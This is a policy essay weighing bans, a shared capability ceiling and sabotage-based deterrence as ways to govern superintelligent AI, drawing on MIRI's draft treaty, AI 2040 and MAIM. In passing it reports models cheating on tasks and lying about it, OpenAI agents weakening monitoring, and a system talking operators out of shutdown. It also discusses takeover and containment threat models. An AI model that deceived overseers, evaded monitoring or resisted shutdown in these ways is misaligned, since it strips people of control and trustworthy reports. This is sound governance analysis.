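How long guarding a model can delay the spread of its capabilities also depends on the gap between the United States and China. Schmidt now puts that gap at about six months. In 2025 he expected China to take the lead in open-weight models and countries outside the West to mostly use such models. If a Chinese company matches a guarded American model six months later and publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and guarding the American model has delayed the spread of that capability by six months. That may be long enough to repair the software the model could attack, but the capability still spreads. For the delay to last longer, China would have to guard its strongest models too.

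## The case for prohibiting such systems until they can be shown safe

People who favour a prohibition want nobody to build the strongest systems until there is good evidence that people can control them. They think such a system could itself be dangerous, on an army base as much as in a company's data centre. Guards can keep thieves away from it, but they offer little protection against harm the system causes on its own.

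The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

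The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates, and the institute's count later reached 71,390. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. That is a large margin, but respondents could agree without making the sacrifices a ban would require.

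The Statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how. It also covers only superintelligence, so the systems that already make inventions would stay legal. A government that wanted to comply would have to decide how far below superintelligence to set the limit.

### The argument for a worldwide halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the Statement's demand into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their case rests on four claims, and critics dispute each one.

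Supporters of prohibition argue that nobody can yet make a superintelligent system reliably safe. Developers can train a model towards a goal, but nobody can write a goal directly into the model's weights or inspect them to see which goal it has learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system does what they wrote but not what they intended, much as people exploit loopholes in a law. Or they may specify it well, but the system learns a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training and leads to different behaviour only once the system is in use. Scher and colleagues add that developers haven't solved much easier problems, since users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it. The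 two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring are later evidence of the same kind.

Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do the missing safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems that are good enough may not be safe to rely on. This makes the plan risky but doesn't mean it would fail. TASTE gives their caution some support, because a leading model in it judged safety proposals less well than human researchers did.

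Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but that doesn't work if the first serious failure can't be undone. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted terrorism or mass unemployment, but not a takeover by systems that nobody could switch off. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that no other industry could get permission to run such a risk. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which regulators have applied to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The principle requires people to evaluate a risk before they take it when the potential catastrophe is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is.

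One objection is that these percentages are opinions about something that has never happened, and that most of the survey's respondents gave a figure below 10%. Another is that societies usually manage dangerous technologies by building defences. The draft's answer is that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have the new tools first. The defenders came first with HAWK, but nothing guarantees that order.

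Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped its companies, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the same gap that Schmidt gives. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Stopping alone could still be useful as a first step. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the US government ask companies to halt their largest training runs, invite other states to do the same, and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse. He also thinks that only an international agreement could make the halt last.

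Rival states may not agree to a ban. Supporters answer that a system nobody can control is useless to the state that builds it, so each state has its own reason to abstain. Aguirre points out that no army has bred genetically engineered soldiers, though it is probably possible, and that the major powers chose this restraint themselves. But this argument works only for leaders who believe that control would fail. Leaders who trust their own engineers to control such a system will see a ban as giving up a decisive advantage.

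Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. Interest had grown by September 2026, when several leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical measures. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

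### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft limits the size of training runs, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and the run may use only methods on an agreed list |
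| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s from the first section would use about 350 times the computation the ceiling allows, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same computation.

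Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast, and slightly better use of the hardware. On either estimate, the owner of one unmonitored cluster could soon complete a run that should have had approval, but would need years for a forbidden one, and AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years.

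The rule works by making cheating slow, so it depends on small clusters staying separate. A hundred such clusters working together could finish a forbidden run in 18 days. The draft therefore counts chips that share a job over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

A large data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so monthly inspections could miss an entire training run. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared sites. Destroying the chips would be safer, since a state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity, but Scher and colleagues decided against it so that people could keep using existing models.

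A limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the draft also restricts research. The restriction covers better ways to train general-purpose models and the design of better AI chips, while research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. But when Congress passed that law, the government already held most of the relevant knowledge. AI methods are in published papers and known to people at many companies, including about 5,000 people at the leading companies by the draft's estimate. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and defend them only as necessary.

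Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans and may escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres. A state may take these "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, even if the target never signed. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and a council led by the United States and China reviews the action. A state can withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters, and it can still be attacked afterwards.

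This threat might deter a small country. It is much less credible between the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war. A state allowed to strike on its own reading of the evidence could also use that evidence as an excuse for a war it wanted for other reasons. The draft forbids this, but the review may come after the attack.

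Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments new powers over computing and researchers, which some governments would abuse. They think having no agreement would be worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, could hold unrivalled power.

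The draft forbids new training but lets people keep running the models they have, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. TasteVal suggests that this assumption is out of date and that the best models of late 2026 could do much more. If states adopted the draft today, autonomous invention would remain legal on every existing model. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, and wrote that once a model can automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspection. This is also their main argument against waiting for clearer signs of danger.

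### Forbidding a property instead of a scale

Other proposals target the properties that make a system dangerous. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. Systems with one or two of these properties would face moderate rules. A developer that wanted to combine all three would need official approval of its safety plan before training the system and, before releasing it, a guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level.

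Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so liability would apply sooner. The makers of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. A company could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then choose not to build systems with all three properties.

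Two limits on computation support these rules and are meant to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. No system could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which is about the speed of 250,000 H100s running at their usual rate. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, so the 100-day run would be legal. If a small model were trained on a larger one's answers, the computation used to train the larger one would count toward the small model's total, because otherwise developers could easily get around the limit.

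By Aguirre's definitions, the strongest agents of 2026 probably have all three properties already. The definition of autonomy includes any system that someone could easily make autonomous. This breadth is necessary because a short program can turn a passive model into an agent, but it also means that almost any general and intelligent model counts as autonomous. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others.

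In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, propose a limit based on autonomy alone. Their concerns include fraud, privacy and accidents as well as loss of control. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code, so nobody has fixed in advance what it can do. They would forbid only this level, because the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

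How much a ban on fully autonomous AI would forbid depends on the wording. The table of levels in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" counts any model that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary programming assistants and the Coder in TasteVal. Elsewhere the paper adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", so an assistant confined to a sealed test environment might be allowed. The paper also found no clear benefit in full autonomy, a claim that was easier to maintain in February 2025 than it is now that PSI's system has proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

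Campaigners have since proposed rules based on other properties. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition, would forbid AI systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction or resist shutdown. In September 2026, the *Statement on RSI 2026*, from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Such rules address the feared events more directly than a FLOP limit does, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a system's abilities.

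Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would have no goals in the world. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Its training would reward only accurate explanation, whereas developers today often train models by trial and error to achieve a goal, or to please the people who rate their answers. To stop the system from making a forecast come true by announcing it, users could ask what would happen if it didn't exist.

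The system could suggest hypotheses and work out which experiment would best distinguish between them, and people would decide whether to run it. It could also check AI agents' plans and block those that seemed too dangerous. If it worked, a ban on autonomous systems would hold back far less invention, because much of that work could continue without autonomy. But the 2025 paper only sets out a research plan, and the system is not finished. A user could also turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asked which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carried it out and reported the result. A second copy of the system could refuse such questions, but someone who stole the weights could remove that safeguard.

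### The discoveries a ban would delay

Supporters of a ban expect it to preserve many of AI's benefits. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023. That is well below even MIRI's 10²² threshold. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if no larger ones were built.

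The results of 2026 make a ban harder to accept, because they show that it would delay defensive discoveries along with dangerous ones. They came from large general-purpose models, the kind the MIRI draft would stop. Had the draft taken effect when Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, there would probably have been no proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, and people might have found HAWK's weakness only after governments and companies had come to rely on it.

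Aguirre accepts that a ban would delay cures and that this is a real loss. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone would eventually get the benefits, while a mistake could be permanent. But about 60 million people die each year, so 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year ban. If stronger AI would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, the ban would cause 120 million deaths, equal to about 1.5% of the 8 billion people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the ban would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI would have prevented all the deaths, for instance by curing ageing, the ban would have to lower the risk by 15 points, which is more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

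The calculation is crude. It assumes that the benefits would arrive at once, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a ban for a much smaller reduction in risk. Still, it shows that the size of the risk and the length of the ban both matter. The risk also has to be lower when the ban ends for the wait to be worthwhile.

### What would end a ban

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers should have a years-long record of solving safety problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project should do the building. They think this may take decades.

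Safety would be hard to show in advance because nobody can test a superintelligence without having one. Researchers can build up a good record on weaker systems, but MIRI itself argues that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so powerful that we couldn't recover from a failure. If so, that record is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. The ban could also slow the safety research needed to lift it, since some methods need to be tested on stronger models. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers still have plenty to learn about existing models, but neither fully solves the problem.

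Aguirre would prefer a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in aviation. The best reason would be a mathematical proof. People can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expected AI to extend this to much longer ones. The length of the Riemann proof suggests he was right about the scale.

But unlike the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that an AI system is safe has no agreed statement. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. A narrower claim, such as that the operators can always shut a program down, is easier to state. Even then, the proof covers only what is in its description of the world, and a superintelligent system might find a way to avoid shutdown that the description omits, such as persuading the operators not to press the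 button.

A complete proof of safety may never come, so a ban that waited for one could last indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute asks for scientific consensus, which is easier to reach but depends on whose opinion counts. Governments could instead accept evidence that people can supervise and contain each new system, but they would then need to let developers build systems slightly stronger than the last, which a complete halt would not allow.

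## The case for a shared ceiling under joint inspection

Under a shared ceiling, rival states would agree on how capable an AI system may be, inspect each other's data centres, and raise the limit together as they learned to control stronger systems. The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. In the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, a race to superintelligence ends either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently.

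Plan A is a recommendation written as a scenario. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". The story runs year by year from 2027 to 2040. In it, the US government makes only good decisions, while other countries act as the team thinks they really would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the six authors chose this form because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. A story can test whether the steps of a plan fit together, but it can't show that a real president would take the first one, because the authors decide what the president in the story does.

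### From chip factories to superintelligence

In the story, AI companies are on course to automate all their own research by 2030. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts, partly because its leaders also fear losing control and partly because China is behind. Neither side trusts the other, so the terms have to hold even if both try to cheat.

The two governments first take joint control of new chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The factories may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check.

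Next, inspectors locate existing chips, of which the team thinks they could trace about 98.5%. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them at once. Within a year, the inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft's limit is much stricter, at 16. A company just below the 2,800 threshold could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI would allow, in about ten days. But that run would be tiny in a world with some 280 million H100-equivalents, and the team is mainly worried about projects that could rival the leaders.

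All new training stops during this first year, though people can keep using existing models. The chips then move to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls whitesites, where the other country's auditors can see what the machines are doing.

Under the team's plan, training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together and by the same amount. The existing companies still build and sell the models, and customers everywhere can use them. The companies must publish nearly all their research but keep the weights secret. Guarded facilities on Schmidt's model would protect the weights and the unpublished research. The team wants most progress to come from adding chips and as little as possible from better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once it has leaked.

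The ceiling would still allow autonomous invention. The team is counting on AI systems to cure diseases and make countries rich. In its economic model, American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, though the team doesn't trust the exact figures. The main exception is the invention of better AI, and models released to the public are supposed to be bad at AI research.

In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, both countries stop raising the ceiling. Until researchers know how to make AI trustworthy, safety rests mainly on confining the systems to secure data centres, where people and other AIs watch what they do. Alexander concedes that this would not contain a superintelligence. During the halt, enormous numbers of expert-level AIs work on how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040 the governments judge the problem solved, hand some powers over to AI and allow a careful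 advance to superintelligence. Alexander chose that date partly for the sake of the story, and writes that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

By 2034 in the story, the world has the computing power of 60 billion H100s, about 200 times as much as at the start. If the agreement collapsed then, the race would resume much faster than before. The two states therefore make their new data centres easy to destroy. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, each within reach of the rival's forces, and later chips carry software that lets either government halt them. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the deterrence that Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks proposed in 2025, except that both sides would agree to it in advance.

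### Why the ceiling moves

Alexander opposes waiting longer mainly because agreements between rivals decay, as the nuclear arms treaties did. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the team itself estimates about a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. That leaves about a 52% chance that the deal will stay intact for the ten years the plan needs. If the risk were the same in every decade, the chance would fall to 27% for 20 years and 4% for 50.

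Hidden chips are another reason to raise the ceiling over time. The team calculates that if China had concealed 1.5% of its computing power, a secret project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. A rising ceiling keeps the projects that obey the rules ahead of the secret one, which could catch up and pass them if the ceiling were permanent.

Ordinary technical progress also makes a fixed limit harder to enforce. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander estimates that the price of computation falls 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $28 million in ten years, even if nobody improved the algorithms. Once a university could afford to train a dangerous system, inspecting the largest data centres would no longer be enough. Alexander adds that waiting is also dangerous, since stronger AI might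 help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

The regulators are supposed to raise the ceiling only when it is safe, but these arguments would put them under pressure to raise it sooner, because they would know that the agreement might not survive a long delay. The plan allows the halt to continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved, but the agreement would then face the same decay as a ban.

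### The odds

The team thinks its plan will probably not happen. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors see a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% from a supplement in which five of the authors gave separate figures for each course the United States might take. Eli Lifland, one of those five, also estimated how well each course would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029.

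| What the United States does | Chance that it happens (five authors) | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees a verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| Sabotages China's projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
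| Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other options in the table. The numbers are the judgements of people who designed the plan, and a reader who thinks today's methods already keep AI under control would put a much higher number in the last row.

Even with Plan A in place, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would call such a risk unacceptable, but Kokotajlo says every alternative is worse.

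The plan is unlikely to be adopted, but Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, gave a more practical reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Greenblatt thinks the plan would still achieve much of what it is meant to if governments carried it out badly or only in part, as long as they kept the inspections and the open research.

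### Shutting everything down

The team also sketches a Plan S, for shutdown, in which states stop frontier progress for at least a few years and perhaps indefinitely, much as under the MIRI draft. In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". It prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to be hard to agree on and likely to break down eventually, restarting the race.

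Plan S is attractive because nobody has to control AI systems as clever as the best human experts, or rely on those systems' advice about safety. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who do safety research with AI to settle on wrong answers and push ahead when they should stop. According to Mowshowitz, Soares still thinks Plan A might be worth attempting because it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

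One commenter on the announcement suggested making a shutdown last by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the engineers. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again might take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another agreement. The team replied that this would make a hidden project more dangerous. Under Plan A, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little because the legal projects are vastly larger and keep improving, but after a shutdown it might be the best in the world. The commenter answered that chips mostly fail after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that its AI would have no robot factories or drone armies to take over. The team did not think the comparison was obvious either way.

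The choice depends largely on how long an agreement can last. If it holds for only a decade or so, Plan A would at least have produced safety research and some of the benefits of AI, while a shutdown would mostly have delayed the problem. If states can keep an agreement for generations, Plan S avoids a gamble that Plan A takes in the 2030s. The commenter hoped for a century in which the great powers became as friendly as France and Germany are now. Plan S would also delay most of the medical benefits that weighed so heavily against a ban in the previous section's calculation. An intermediate version of Plan A would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more freely. A supporter who had worked on the project thought this alone might provide 15 to 30 more years.

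### Whether it is a bargain

Plan A gives both governments inspectors and the means to wreck each other's data centres, but no procedure for settling a disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a published critique, takes an example from Plan A's own story. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it because safety tests before release would no longer mean much, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States bans it too.

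The critic argues that states sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Without such a procedure, a government joining Plan A would accept a definite new danger, that its rival could cripple its economy, in return for protection from an uncertain one. It might also fear that the rival would use this power for some other purpose. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by provoking the destruction of both sides' chips. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect a launch, but no instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether one had.

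Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks that even without one, seeing each other's research and being able to stop each other would be a great improvement on the present. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, he said that hundreds of officials in each government would be in constant touch. He compared this to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two planned the war together while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The alliance is a good example of cooperation without trust, but the allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation ended soon after they defeated it.

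Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both sides. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the terms preserved a clear American lead, Beijing would see them as containment. He argues that inspections can show whether a state is keeping its promises but can't give it a reason to continue. He also thinks the team wrongly assumes that America can command its industries as China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as America is.

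China may not think it needs a deal. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* put the American lead in AI at about eight months and noted that China is ahead in batteries, power stations, industrial robots and much else. Its leaders might see no reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to prevent a defeat they don't expect. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's motive but said it would strengthen America's, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but it means the side with the strongest reason to sign changes with the state of the race. The best time to agree may therefore be when neither side is sure who is ahead.

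### Whether the halt would hold, and whether it would end

Slowing algorithmic progress is harder than counting chips. Another comment on the announcement describes an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Some academics suspect the dataset has made the company's model cleverer. The American regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time they have talked to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter doubts that regulators working like this could slow progress by more than half.

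The team's main answer is that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they must share them with competitors. This is plausible, but many researchers want to publish and might welcome a rule requiring everyone to do so. A participant in the discussion reported that Romeo Dean, who led the team's work on verification, found this point compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The slowdown would then depend heavily on the regulator with 200 staff.

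Others fear that the halt would never end. A reader of Mowshowitz's article objected to making companies show that their systems are safe, because sceptics could block them forever by asking for more evidence. The story avoids this by having research succeed in time for 2040. Kokotajlo is optimistic because he thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. But he is not sure that even a decade would be enough, and people would first have to establish that those AIs were trustworthy.

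### Surveillance

If most work passes through AI systems, whoever monitors the data centres may be able to read almost everything. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would fit the data centres with taps that let governments read what the models are processing. The plan would allow services that keep no record of users' requests, but would cap them at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A further 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic form of this protection, and up to 100 billion could offer none. Full privacy would therefore cover about one millionth of the total computing capacity. The plan would also ban new open-weight models above a certain strength, so people who wanted privacy could not run a leading model on their own machines.

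Alexander replies that the chip rules resemble those for medicines such as Xanax. Factories and buyers register and submit to inspection, and hardly anyone else notices. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because the rules cover chips that train AI, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. He admits that the ban on new open-weight models is a loss of freedom, though he suspects that companies will stop giving away such expensive models anyway.

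This is a good answer to people who fear inspectors in their homes, but the critic worried about what governments could read in the data centres. Kokotajlo made a larger concession on that point, saying the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. He also argued that people would be freer with many AI companies in several countries than with one or two dominant ones, and the team expects about ten companies to be within reach of the leader by 2035. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

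### Taking only part of the plan

Some critics would start with smaller steps. Friedman suggests advance notices, limited access to declared civilian sites, shared tests for particular dangers and crisis hotlines, and treats a full agreement as a distant possibility. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is near, and thinks disagreement over this question explains most of the dispute about Plan A. He proposes that both camps agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Those who think the fears are exaggerated could sign because they expect these events never to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such a promise and who would keep it, since people have ignored many supposed red lines before.

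Kokotajlo himself now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which leaves less time than the story allows, because the fictional president makes the first call after that date.

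Plan A's openness about research has won more outside praise than any other part of the plan. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this openness would make regulation far simpler. For a recent report on the risks at four AI companies, METR had to justify every question in advance. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail, and the companies could black out anything they wanted in their answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. If the research were public, engineers at rival companies, who understand it best, would have a strong reason to point out dangerous practices.

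The METR researcher doesn't expect the methods to be published. Companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead. Another reader noted that a government that regretted publication could not make the methods secret again. Placing outside auditors within the companies is more realistic, and the researcher thinks it could achieve a lot. Auditors can discover that an American company is using a dangerous training method, but the company has a strong reason to continue if Chinese companies are free to use it.

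## The case against binding limits between rivals

Most opponents of binding limits accept that advanced AI could do harm. Some expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Others want each government to make its own AI safe for its own reasons and to share what it learns with its rival. Still others think limits would do more harm than good, because they would make the United States lose its lead over China, delay discoveries, or distract governments from better defences.

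### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state were about to build superintelligence, its rivals would try to sabotage the project first. That state might soon invent weapons that could disable everyone else's nuclear forces, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure the others. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. For this reason, they warn against a "Manhattan Project", which they say wrongly assumes that rivals "will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

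MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the steps by which the sabotage would escalate. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model while it trains. It could then move to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether milder action is enough.

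Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how states could keep deterrence from escalating into war. They say governments should tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go, and keep talking as the technology changes. Governments should also let inspectors in, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. The original strategy also recommends building data centres in remote places, where a strike would endanger fewer civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives just two conditions for stability: each state must be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it.

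These conditions fit badly with Schmidt's earlier proposal for guarded facilities. RAND's level 5 is meant to keep out the best intelligence agencies, which are the ones that would have to get in for covert sabotage to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. If a state guarded its model weights closely but left its power lines exposed, a rival would still have few ways to interfere without openly attacking.

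### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim sees it coming, and it knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to hit back, and they would almost certainly get through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think four of these features are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

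Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The saboteur acts first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not need an arsenal that can survive an attack. Fear of sabotage can also deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible. This reply answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but a state that acts first has even more need of a clear trigger and good intelligence, because if it misreads the evidence, it will have attacked a rival that was doing nothing unusual.

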